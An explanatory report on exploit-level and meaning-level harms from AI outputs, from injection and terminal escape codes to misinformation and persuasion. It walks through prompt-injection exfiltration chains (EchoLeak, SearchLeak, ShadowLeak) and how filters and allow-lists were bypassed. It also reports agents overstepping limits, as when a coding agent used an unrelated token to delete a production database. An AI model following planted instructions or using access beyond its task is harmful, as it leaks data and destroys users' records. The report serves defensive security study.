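# Exploit-level and meaning-level threats in AI outputs

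## Two ways an AI system's output can do harm

An AI system's output is anything it produces for a person or another program to take in, such as text in a chat window, an image, a file, or a command. Output can do harm in two ways, and one piece of text can do harm in both. It can exploit the software that processes it, as when text runs as a program. It can also do harm through what a person understands from it, as with a convincing falsehood or instructions for making a poison.

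Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to cut down on salt, and the reply contains three things that should not be there. The first is a line of code after a script tag, which marks it as a program for a web browser to run. The second is the false claim that sodium bromide is a safe substitute for table salt. The third is an instruction to any AI system that summarises the conversation to leave out the warnings.

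The reply travels through an *output channel*, which is any route by which an AI system's output reaches something else, such as a screen, a file, a database, a tool or another model. A *receiver* takes in the output and acts on it. It can be software, a language model or a person. Here, the browser receives the reply first. Its *parser*, the part of a program that reads text and works out its structure, finds the tag. Its *renderer*, the part that turns text and markup into what appears on the screen and sometimes fetches images or links to do so, displays the rest. Then the person reads it. A second model may later receive the whole conversation to summarise.

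The script tag is an *exploit-level threat*, which is harm that comes from how a receiving system processes an output, regardless of how a person would interpret it. The bromide claim is a *meaning-level threat*, which is harm that comes from what a human reader understands, believes or does because of an output. The reader need not be deceived. Weapon instructions are also a meaning-level threat, including when a user extracts them with a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The sentence for the next AI is an attempt at *prompt injection*, which is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. It fits neither definition well.

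Different threats have led to different defences. Against the script tag, a web developer can use *output encoding*, which rewrites special characters so that the receiving program treats them as plain data. Encoding doesn't stop the bromide claim, because the harm is in its meaning. An *output classifier*, a model that judges whether another model's output is harmful and blocks it if so, might catch the claim or miss it. A *structural defence* is a system design that limits what untrusted text can cause, without having to recognise bad text. One such design reduces the *channel capacity*, the most information an output can carry, measured in bits. A system that can only choose among k options sends at most log2 k bits per answer, so eight options allow three bits, which leaves little room for code or rhetoric. A defence *transfers* if it was built for one kind of threat and also reduces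 the other. Encoding clearly doesn't transfer to the bromide claim, but it is less obvious whether the other defences transfer.

### From syntactic attacks to cognitive ones

The distinction is older than today's language models. In *The Mesh and the Net*, an essay on the future of warfare for the US National Defense University, Libicki (1994) sorted attacks on computer networks into three levels. A physical attack hits wires and electronics. A syntactic attack disables the network's operating logic and makes it crash. A semantic attack leaves the network working but inserts false statements into it as if they were real.

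Libicki was fairly relaxed about viruses because computers of the time took in data from many outside sources but rarely took in programs, and data does nothing until a program acts on it. Libicki expected viruses to become more of a concern as networks began to pass code around with the data. The script tag in the chatbot's reply crosses this boundary between data and programs, because the browser treats as a program part of what the web developer thought was data.

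The victims in Libicki's semantic examples are mostly machines. If a nuclear reactor shuts itself down when its sensors detect early signs of an earthquake, an attacker can feed the sensors false signs and cause a power crisis. Invented case reports can lead a network of medical programs to recommend a drug too widely. Libicki's *What Is Information Warfare?* characterizes a system under such an attack as one that runs, and that everyone believes is running correctly, but that gives answers "at variance with reality". Libicki expected the safeguards to include human oversight, to catch data that a computer would accept but a person would recognize as false.

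In 2000 it was the person who failed to see through it. On 25 August the press-release service Internet Wire received a forged e-mail that appeared to come from the company Emulex and reported that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its earnings. Internet Wire posted the news unchecked. The stock fell from $113 to $43, and about $2.5 billion of market value disappeared for some hours. The security writer Bruce Schneier took the hoax as an illustration of a "third wave" of attacks, after the physical and the syntactic. Schneier's *The Third Wave of Network Attacks* (2000) credits Libicki with the three levels but describes semantic attacks as ones that "target the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content". Machines remained on the list of victims all the same. A program, Schneier argued, cannot demand the corroboration that people have learned to look for, and the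 heaviest losers in the Emulex hoax were people with preprogrammed sell orders. (Such orders react to a price. They could do their damage without any program reading the press release.)

"Semantic attack" could now mean a lie told to a machine or a lie told to a person. The Semantic Hacking Project, which ran at Dartmouth College from 2001 to 2003, called the second kind "cognitive". *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003) compared Libicki's use of "semantic" with Schneier's, then distinguished autonomous attacks from cognitive ones. An *autonomous* attack operates entirely within computers and networks. The paper's example is a flaw in older versions of a Microsoft web server that could give an attacker administrator access without any user doing anything. A *cognitive* attack succeeds only if human users change their behaviour. Thompson's *Semantic Information Infrastructure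 Protection* kept "semantic" for the wider class, with misinformation fed to autonomous agents on a battlefield as a primary example, and used "cognitive" for attacks on a human user.

Cybenko and colleagues also offered an explanation for why computer security had paid cognitive attacks so little attention. The traditional definition of computer security, which they trace to a 1981 discussion by Landwehr, covers the unauthorised disclosure, modification and withholding of information. A person who posts a lie on an open message board does none of these. The chatbot's bromide claim falls outside the definition even more clearly, because the system is permitted to send the answer and the user is permitted to read it. Thompson and Guillory (2025) connect this work to generative AI in their retrospective, *The history of the semantic hacking project*. One of their cases closely resembles Emulex.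 In 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a 15-minute dip in the US stock market.

### The paper test

People who think about messages from extraterrestrials have made the same distinction. Their problem is similar because the sender is unknown, may be much cleverer than the reader, and can affect Earth only through the message's effect on whatever receives it. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) describe a malicious broadcast that could either damage human technology, like a computer virus, or lead people into something that looks benign but ends in destruction, such as building a dangerous device.

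Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, asked whether anyone could make an interstellar message safe to study. They start with an easy case, a message that is just a picture. In a public decoding challenge from 2017, the mock message was a stream of 1,902,341 bits, each standing for a black or white pixel. Once researchers know this, they can print the picture and study it on paper. Hippke and Learned observe that any harm must then come from what the message means, since a virus can't run on paper. Even a short threat to blow up the sun could cause panic, whether or not it was true.

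Hippke and Learned suggest printing a message on paper as a way of handling it. Their observation can easily be adapted to classify the harms of any output, though they don't use it that way. The test is to ask what harm would remain if a person read the output on paper. Any harm that remains is meaning-level, and the rest is exploit-level because it needs a machine.

The printout has to show the raw characters, because if the browser renders the chatbot's reply before printing it, the script has already run. Hippke and Learned describe a related problem with TeX, which scientists use to typeset equations. TeX is a complete programming language, so a message that needs typesetting is code and could contain a virus. Compressed messages raise the same problem, because the instructions for unpacking them are code, and nobody can carry out billions of such steps by hand. Hippke and Learned use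 the word "impossible" in their title because they hold that nobody can assess the technical risk beforehand for anything more complex than plain text or easily printable images. The worst case they consider is a message that contains an artificial intelligence, which they compare to an AI system that researchers keep on an isolated computer and question through text. They expect it to eventually persuade its keepers to release it. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, had already raised both dangers for the outputs of AI systems. A system might persuade an operator to release it, or it might hide exploits against image-processing software in the pictures it produces.

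On paper, the script tag in the reply about salt is a few words and some angle brackets, which most readers would take for a printing error. No harm remains, so by this test the threat is exploit-level.

The bromide claim is just as harmful in a printed letter as on a screen. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* describes a similar real case. A man who had consulted ChatGPT replaced the sodium chloride in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. He went to an emergency room hallucinating and believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromism, a disorder that doctors now rarely see.

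When the sentence addressed to the next AI works, it works because of its meaning. Like the script tag, it is harmless to a person reading it on paper, but no parser mistakes it for markup, and a model could still read every word of it after encoding.

Printing the text on paper does not reliably make it harmless either, because models can now read paper. *SceneTAP*, an earlier study summarised in *Devil in the Lens* (2026), found that adversarial text could still mislead vision-language models (models that take in images as well as text) after it was printed and photographed in a real scene. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm controlled by a GPT-4o agent. When experimenters placed an artwork containing the phrase "stop look around" nearby, the agent raised a false safety alert and refused a legitimate request. In a companion trial, the agent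 made the opposite mistake when it ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint and went ahead with moving a toy rabbit into a box. A rule to disregard all writing in view would therefore also have been wrong. The paper test rests on the assumption that the reader is human, but the reader of this part of the reply may be a model.

### Two questions in one

The trouble comes from the definitions of "exploit-level" and "meaning-level", which combine two questions. The first is whether the output's recipient is software, a model or a person. The second is whether the output *acts by form*, through its characters and structure, or *acts by meaning*, through what it says. These look like the same question when the only examples are the script tag, which acts by form on software, and the bromide claim, which acts by meaning on a person.

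Libicki's reactor example shows that a meaning-level threat can also affect software. The false readings the software receives are well-formed numbers, and they do damage by reporting an earthquake that isn't happening.

People, too, can be harmed by the form of a message alone, without believing or even understanding it. The Epilepsy Society, a British charity, has reported an attack in which strangers sent hundreds of flashing images to its Twitter account and its followers, several of whom said they had seizures as a result. Section 183 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* covers sending flashing images electronically, for instance where the sender could reasonably foresee that someone with epilepsy would see them. False communications are a separate offence under section 179.

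Form can affect a language model too, although the evidence for this is newer and less settled. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model that they trained on those numbers picked up the trait, even though a person reading them would find nothing about owls. According to Nature Asia, the researchers say that the mechanism is still unclear and that the traits they tested were simple. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect may not generalize to models trained in other ways.

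Crossing the two questions gives six combinations. The table is this report's own device, and none of the works above contains it.

| Receiver | Acts by form | Acts by meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | A script tag in a chatbot's reply runs in the browser | False earthquake readings make a reactor shut itself down |
| Language model | Lists of numbers pass one model's traits to another model in training | A sentence in a conversation gets the next AI to leave out the warnings |
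| Person | A flashing image sets off a seizure | A false claim about bromide leads a reader to poison himself |

The two familiar threats sit in the top left and bottom right corners. The definitions fit the other cases less well. Taken literally, they make the false earthquake reading exploit-level, because the harm comes from how a system processes it, even though it doesn't resemble an exploit in the usual sense. The flashing image hardly fits either definition. The paper test is no more precise. It reliably identifies the bottom right cell but groups the other five together as harms that disappear in print, unless a camera reads the page. Other ways of drawing the line also miss some distinctions, and published risk lists draw it in several places. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on language models, classifies attacks by what the model does. An attack counts as a bypass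 of safety training if it succeeds once the model outputs harmful text, such as malware source code, and as a hijacking if it succeeds once the model executes an action. That rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for who receives the text.

The column is often a better guide than the row for choosing a defence. Output encoding stops the script tag but is useless against the threat one cell to the right. For the reactor, Libicki proposed using sensors of different types in different places and dividing the decision between people and machines. Both are ways to check whether a statement is true, and the reader of the bromide claim needs such a check too. In the other column, a program can refuse to play a flashing animation without understanding what it depicts, much as it can escape an angle bracket.

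The threat in the language model's row is harder to block. To summarise the conversation about salt, the second model has to process the meaning of every sentence, including the one addressed to it, so no rewriting of characters can block that meaning and still let the model write the summary.

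## Outputs that attack the software receiving them

Applications built on language models often pass the model's text to other software in a web page, a database query or a shell command (a line of text that an operating system carries out). The receiving program then has to separate the instructions in that text from the content. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, guidance from a software security non-profit, also lists file paths and e-mail templates as places where this goes wrong. It recommends treating the model like any other user and checking its output before passing it on. The same output has the same effect on the receiving program whether an attacker steered the model or the model made a mistake.

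### A surname in a database query

Suppose a company has a model read customers' letters and pick out each sender's surname, which an application then looks up in the customer database. The simplest way to write the application is to join strings: the first part of a query, then the surname, then a closing quotation mark. For a customer called Smith, the result in SQL, the usual language for database queries, is

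`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks show the database's parser where the surname starts and stops. Then a letter arrives from a Ms O'Brien, and the application sends

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The parser reads the apostrophe in O'Brien as the closing quotation mark, so it takes the surname to be O and treats Brien as code. Brien is not valid SQL at that point, and the database returns an error. This happens even though the model copied the name correctly and nobody attacked anything. If the text after the apostrophe had been valid SQL, the database would have run it with the same privileges as the rest of the query, which is the aim of an *injection attack*.

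In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) describe the general problem using a sender that encodes a message M as E(M) and a receiver that decodes it with a function D. An attacker can exploit any case where D(E(M)) ≠ M, because the receiver then acts on a different message from the one the sender meant. For example, when M is the name O'Brien, E wraps it in quotation marks, and D, the database's parser, recovers only the O.

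A *parameterised query* (or prepared statement) avoids the problem by sending the query and the name separately. The application first sends

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`

The database parses this and fixes its structure as one table, one comparison and one missing value. The application supplies O'Brien as the value only after that. The database doesn't parse the value as part of the query, so it treats the apostrophe as an ordinary character in a name, and no value can change the query's structure. If the model writes the whole query, as it does in products that let people query a database in plain English, there is no fixed structure for the placeholder to protect.

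Web pages have the same weakness. A browser reads an angle bracket as the start of a tag, so the script in the salt reply runs if the application inserts the reply into the page unencoded. Output encoding turns the bracket into `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a bracket instead of treating it as the start of a tag. OWASP's guidance calls for encoding suited to the place where the text will go. For example, the characters `&lt;` are harmless in the text of a web page, but in a shell the ampersand and the semicolon can each end one command and begin another. It is safer to start the program directly with a list of arguments, which bypasses the shell's parser much as a parameterised query bypasses the search for quotation marks. The program may still interpret an argument as one of its own options, so the developer has to guard against that separately.

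*Curing the Vulnerable Parser* (Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues, 2017) describes parameterised queries as a special case of an *unparser*. The application fills in a structured object without handling special characters. A single component then uses the grammar of the output language to write the object out as text, encoding whatever needs it. The paper criticises the common advice to "sanitise" text by searching for bad fragments, because whether text is safe depends on the whole text, not just a few characters. Internet Explorer 8 had a filter that rewrote web pages to disarm suspected scripts, and it made some harmless pages vulnerable.

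### Terminals

A terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, displays ordinary text but also acts on *ANSI escape sequences*, short runs of characters that change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen. Each begins with an invisible escape character. According to MITRE's *CWE-150*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, people have known since at least 1994 that hostile text could exploit these sequences. Interest in such attacks was high in the early 2000s and has recently revived, partly because of language models.

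*Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in April 2025, reports tests of such sequences on version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding assistant. The assistant was connected to external tools through MCP, a standard for linking AI applications to outside services, and it did not filter escape sequences out of the tools' descriptions and output. A malicious tool could therefore print white text on a white background, or move the cursor back and write a reassuring security report over a suspicious line. It could also clear the screen, or show one web address while linking to another. The model still received the hidden text, while the developer saw nothing wrong in the terminal.

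These tests used text from tools, but a terminal handles a model's own words in the same way. MITRE added advice on language models to its entry in April 2026. It recommends that programs send a terminal only printable characters and white space the developer has deliberately allowed, and rates this as highly effective. Trail of Bits suggests a simpler filter that replaces every escape character with a placeholder, reasoning that all the sequences modern terminals recognise start with that character. MITRE's rule is more robust because it would still work if a terminal had another way of starting a sequence.

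MITRE also considers removing escape codes from the model's vocabulary during training, but rates this as only a limited help because the model might still assemble a code from smaller pieces. A filter just before the terminal works whatever the model does, but it has to cover every route to the user. In one of MITRE's examples, an application stripped escape sequences from a file name in its permission dialog but left them in the name itself, so a user could approve access to the wrong file.

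### Renderers that fetch images

Chat applications usually let models write in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images, and convert it into a web page. Markdown specifies an image by its address, and the application has to request the picture from that address to show it. The server that receives the request can log the whole address, including anything someone has added to it. If a model's reply contains an image address with a line from a private e-mail added to it, the line leaves the company as soon as the reply appears, even if the reader clicks nothing and the picture doesn't exist.

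The usual defence is a *content security policy*. The website sends the browser a list of the places from which a page may load images, scripts and other material, and the browser blocks anything from elsewhere. A strict policy can also block all scripts, which provides a backup when a developer has forgotten to encode something. Links need a separate rule, since a policy on images doesn't stop a person from following a link. An application can remove or block links to destinations that aren't on an approved list, but it also has to check where redirects lead.

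In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs got past defences of both kinds in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a company's e-mail and documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports. An outsider sends an employee an e-mail containing instructions for Copilot, phrased as an ordinary business request so that Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier does not flag it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the e-mail along with internal material and writes an answer that includes an image address with confidential details in it. The employee's browser fetches the image, which sends those details out with the request.

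Two safeguards should have broken this chain after the model had written its answer. Copilot removed external links from its replies, but the filter caught only the common way of writing a Markdown link and missed a second way, which puts the address on a separate line. The content security policy blocked images from unknown domains, but the researchers got round it with a Microsoft Teams preview service, which was on the approved list and would fetch any address passed to it. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker. The policy did stop the browser from loading anything from an unlisted domain, but it didn't restrict what a listed domain could do next.

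Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. Both records list the attack as requiring no privileges and no action by the user. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and reported no known exploitation against customers. The changes reportedly included stripping embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from external content before Copilot reads it. Reddy and Gujral also map a range of defences against the steps of the attack, without running it. They expect that strict limits on where the browser may send requests would stop the automatic leak, as would a proxy that fetches only image addresses the application has signed, but that labelling external text as untrusted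 would not be enough.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot that used invisible characters to hide data in a clickable link. Microsoft fixed that vulnerability in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by not rendering links, a crude solution that doesn't depend on an accurate list of safe links.

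In June 2026 Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another chain in the enterprise version of Copilot, this time requiring one click on a link to a Microsoft website. Microsoft wrapped Copilot's output in a block that browsers display as plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer piece by piece as Copilot produced it, so it had already requested the image before the wrapper was added. The request went to Bing, which was on the approved list and had an image-search feature that fetched whatever address it received. Microsoft has since fixed this too. Varonis recommends checking output at the moment of rendering and reviewing approved lists for any domain that fetches addresses on request.

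Browser policies cannot block requests that don't go through the browser. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that researchers reported in June 2025, the research agent sent the request that leaked data from the provider's side, so the request did not have to pass through the user's browser or their company's monitoring software. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August. For such agents, the list of permitted destinations has to be enforced on the server.

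### Checking the whole message first

Copilot's filters failed in ways that researchers in *language-theoretic security*, or LangSec, had described long before. They start from the observation that a program's valid inputs form a language, in the mathematical sense of a set of strings. The code that checks inputs is a *recogniser* for that language, whether or not its programmer thinks of it that way. Sassaman and colleagues hold that a program is broken if it doesn't recognise its input correctly.

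How hard it is to recognise valid input depends on the language. A checker for a *regular* language needs only a fixed, finite memory. Such a checker can handle a list of dates, but not HTML, the language of web pages, whose elements can nest to any depth. Nesting of this kind requires at least a *context-free* grammar, and the recogniser needs a stack to track what is still open. Some languages are so expressive that no algorithm can reliably tell valid strings from invalid ones. A checker weaker than its language will get some inputs wrong, which is why filters made from regular expressions (search patterns for regular languages) have such a poor record against hostile HTML. The remedy is to choose the simplest input language that will do the job and build the recogniser from its grammar.

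Bratus and colleagues also call for "full recognition before processing", meaning that no other part of the program should touch the input until the recogniser has accepted all of it. They use the term *shotgun parser* for code that scatters its checks among the steps that already use the data. Their best-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A four-byte message could be labelled as containing 65,535 bytes, and the library sent back that many bytes of its memory because it had not compared the two lengths. SearchLeak depended on another form of this mistake, in which the browser acted on parts of an answer before the safeguard had reached them.

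EchoLeak's link filter illustrates another LangSec concern, that two programs may parse the same message differently. Sassaman and colleagues describe an example with the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker requested a certificate for a name that began with PayPal's address, continued with a null character and ended with the attacker's own domain. The certificate authority read the whole name and issued the certificate. Some browsers stopped reading at the null character and accepted the certificate as PayPal's. Ruling out such mismatches requires showing that both parsers accept the same language and interpret it the same way. For context-free grammars in general, no algorithm can decide even whether two grammars G and H generate the same strings, L(G) = L(H). The question is decidable for deterministic context-free grammars, a simpler class that includes the grammars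 of several major databases.

Dejector, a 2005 defence against SQL injection, shows how exact a check can be when these conditions hold. It starts with queries the developer knows to be good, cuts the database's own grammar down to the rules needed to produce them, and generates a recogniser from those rules. A query passes if its structure matches that of a good one. Several rival tools approximated SQL with regular languages, on the assumption that the nesting they could not handle did not come up in practice. Sassaman and colleagues found four places in the grammar of the PostgreSQL database where it did. Because Dejector uses the database's own grammar, its check is tied to a particular version of the parser.

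*Schema validation* is the common way to apply this idea to model output. The developer specifies, for example, that a reply must be an object with two fields, a customer number and one of five permitted actions, and the program rejects anything else. MITRE gives the example of a field meant for colours, where "boat" is invalid even though it contains only ordinary letters. A narrower schema gives a stronger guarantee. If a field accepts free text, it can hold a script, a lie or an instruction to another model, and the object will still be valid.

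All these defences can be exact because the receiver has a specification. The SQL grammar determines which characters can end a string, and the HTML rules which can open a tag, so a developer can cover every case without anticipating each attack. Detecting whether a polite business e-mail would work as an instruction to a model, as Microsoft's injection classifier had to do, is much harder because no standard defines which sentences a model will follow. The defences are exact only if the software matches its specification. In 2006 PostgreSQL had a flaw in its handling of certain character encodings. A checker that assumed one byte per character could pass a string that the database then read as ending early.

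Some applications are meant to run code that a model has written, so they cannot use encoding to stop the output from running. A recogniser cannot reliably determine whether the code is harmless either. Rice's theorem shows that no general algorithm can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs do, and *LangSec*, a two-page statement of the approach, calls checking arbitrary JavaScript for "benignness" a losing proposition. The remaining defence is to run the code in a *sandbox*, an environment that provides only certain files, connections and computing time. If the sandbox has no holes, the code cannot affect anything outside it, but it can still misuse whatever the developer put inside.

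Interest in applying LangSec to AI is growing. *CBCL* (2026) presents a language for messages between AI agents that follows LangSec principles and ensures that processing any message ends within declared limits. It also cites an argument by von Hippel and Miyazono that AI security is fundamentally a LangSec problem. That seems about right for scripts, escape sequences and image addresses, but the argument is much less convincing for well-formed commands.

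### Valid commands that delete the wrong records

Ms O'Brien now writes to ask the company to delete her records. The model extracts her surname, and the application sends `DELETE FROM customers WHERE surname = ?` with the value O'Brien. The apostrophe causes no trouble, but the database deletes the records of every customer called O'Brien.

None of the defences so far would have detected the error. The query has the structure the developer intended, the value is a surname, and the application has permission to delete customers. In Sassaman and colleagues' notation, D(E(M)) = M, so the database received exactly the message the application sent, but that message was wrong. A developer could add a rule that cancels any deletion affecting more than one customer. This would protect the other O'Briens if the company had several, but it would not help if the model had chosen the wrong O'Brien's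 customer number.

Bratus and colleagues discuss a much more expensive case from the cryptocurrency Ethereum, where an investment fund called the DAO accepted programs as contracts. The program that emptied the fund was a valid Ethereum program and passed input validation. Attackers have to look for commands that are valid but unwanted, but AI agents also issue such commands by accident.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how often this happens. They built an imaginary shop with a production database and a staging copy for testing, and gave agents running on small open-weight models everyday jobs with a hidden hazard, such as clearing junk out of staging. The main experiment ran 9,468 trials on nine database systems. On one, Valkey, 57 trials ended in permanent data loss. In 23 of these, the agent issued the correct command to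 empty the staging database, but it was connected to production, where every connection started.

The obvious precaution is *least privilege*, giving the agent only the permissions its job requires. Kaya and colleagues followed vendors' guidance where there was any, and removed the agents' permission to drop whole tables or flush whole databases. This eliminated the loss of original records on Valkey and the messaging system Kafka. It made almost no difference on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, because the agents could still delete individual rows or documents. Between a third and a little over half of the remaining loss on those four systems came from agents carrying out deletion instructions planted in the data. An application that deletes records in its normal work needs permission to do so, and that permission also lets it delete the wrong ones. These figures come from an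 analysis the team added after seeing its first results. Larger models might make fewer such mistakes, but the same limit on what permissions can prevent would apply.

Reports from ordinary use suggest that larger models have this problem too. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) reviewed 16,586 user-filed issues about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures, none of which required an attacker. They rated 326 as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved lost data. Because people file reports when something has gone wrong, these counts can't be used to estimate how often failures occur. A command can also do harm without destroying anything. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset, and it ordered an enterprise database at $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400.

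In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. According to Kaya and colleagues, the agent hit a credentials problem during a staging task, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume, which also held the backups. Two months earlier, an agent working for DataTalks.Club ran a command that removes all the infrastructure listed in a file. The file was out of date, and the command also deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) warns that as these tools become more autonomous, the agent's own judgment becomes the only check before an irreversible action.

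Both companies got their data back from copies the agent could not reach. Being able to undo a command has an advantage over every filter in this section, since it works without anyone deciding beforehand whether the command was right. In Kaya and colleagues' trials, the database Cassandra permanently lost no protected records in 432 attempts with its default settings, because it takes a snapshot before dropping or emptying a table. The backup procedures that vendors recommend also restored all the protected records in scripted tests on four other systems. But on MySQL and MariaDB, a new administrator account created by mistake was still there after the restore. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its interface so that deletions no longer take effect immediately.

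## Outputs that harm the people who read them

A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, but it can't undo what a person has learned, believed or done because of an output. A defence against meaning-level threats therefore has to stop the text before anyone reads it or help the reader resist it. Which is realistic depends on how the output causes harm.

Some outputs give the reader a dangerous capability. If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the answer may be entirely true, and the reader gets what they asked for. The victims are the people the reader then attacks. The reader is complicit in the harm and usually initiates it. Instructions for suicide are an exception, because the reader is also the victim.

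Other outputs make the reader believe something false. Someone who replaces table salt with bromide on a chatbot's advice harms only themselves. But a reader can also unknowingly harm someone else by acting on an error, as a nurse might by giving a patient the wrong dose.

An output can also lead readers to act against their own interests without making a false statement. For example, a shopping assistant that secretly works for an insurer can talk a customer into the worse of two policies by describing only its advantages. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that is hidden from the user. By that definition, a chatbot that openly argues for a political candidate persuades people without manipulating them. Most experiments in this area measure persuasion, so they show how much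 a model can influence people but not whether that influence harms them.

The defence depends partly on whether the reader wants the safeguards to work. A voter who asks for a registration deadline does, but a person who wants to build a weapon may spend days trying to defeat them.

### Wrong answers about voting

A model can produce false output without an attacker's involvement. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* traces much of the problem to hallucination, in which a model fills gaps in its training data with plausible inventions, and to users who trust the result without checking it. Its examples include Air Canada, which lost a lawsuit after its chatbot gave travellers wrong information.

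Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) tested seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search summaries, on the US midterm elections of November 2026. The researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% contained a wrong or outdated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or trying to vote on the wrong day.

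Accuracy depended more on the service than on the question. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The services gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude's errors included giving registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that the researchers had used its developer interface for part of their testing, and that some of Claude's safeguards may not have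 been active there. The researchers said they had compared answers obtained with and without the developer interface and found them similar.

NPR also ran its own smaller test with five chatbots and three invented New York voters. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, which included telling them the user was in a hurry, all but Google's Gemini gave at least some of the voters a list. OpenAI objected that the test set out to elicit a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude during one week in September.

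Chatbots' error rates look better or worse depending on what counts as an error and what the chatbot replaces. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated, which is a wider category than wrong. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert, Caulfield, said that a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine "would be ecstatic". None of these tests followed actual voters, so they don't show how many people missed a deadline because of a chatbot.

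### What the persuasion experiments found

Researchers know more about the effects of outputs meant to change readers' minds. The two best-known papers appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the effect is the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.76 points. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word persuasive message from the same model.

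The experiments gave little support to the fear that models would persuade by tailoring arguments to each person. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably equal in size differed by 3.5 points, which the team attributes to training after the main run. The team also trained a reward model, a second model that scored candidate replies by how much they would shift the listener, and had the chatbot send the best of at least twelve. This raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

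Most of the persuasion came from facts, or from claims that looked like facts. Models told to concentrate on information were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive, while those told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than those given the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The team checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, an author of both papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." It seems that a model pushed to produce more and more claims starts to run out of true ones.

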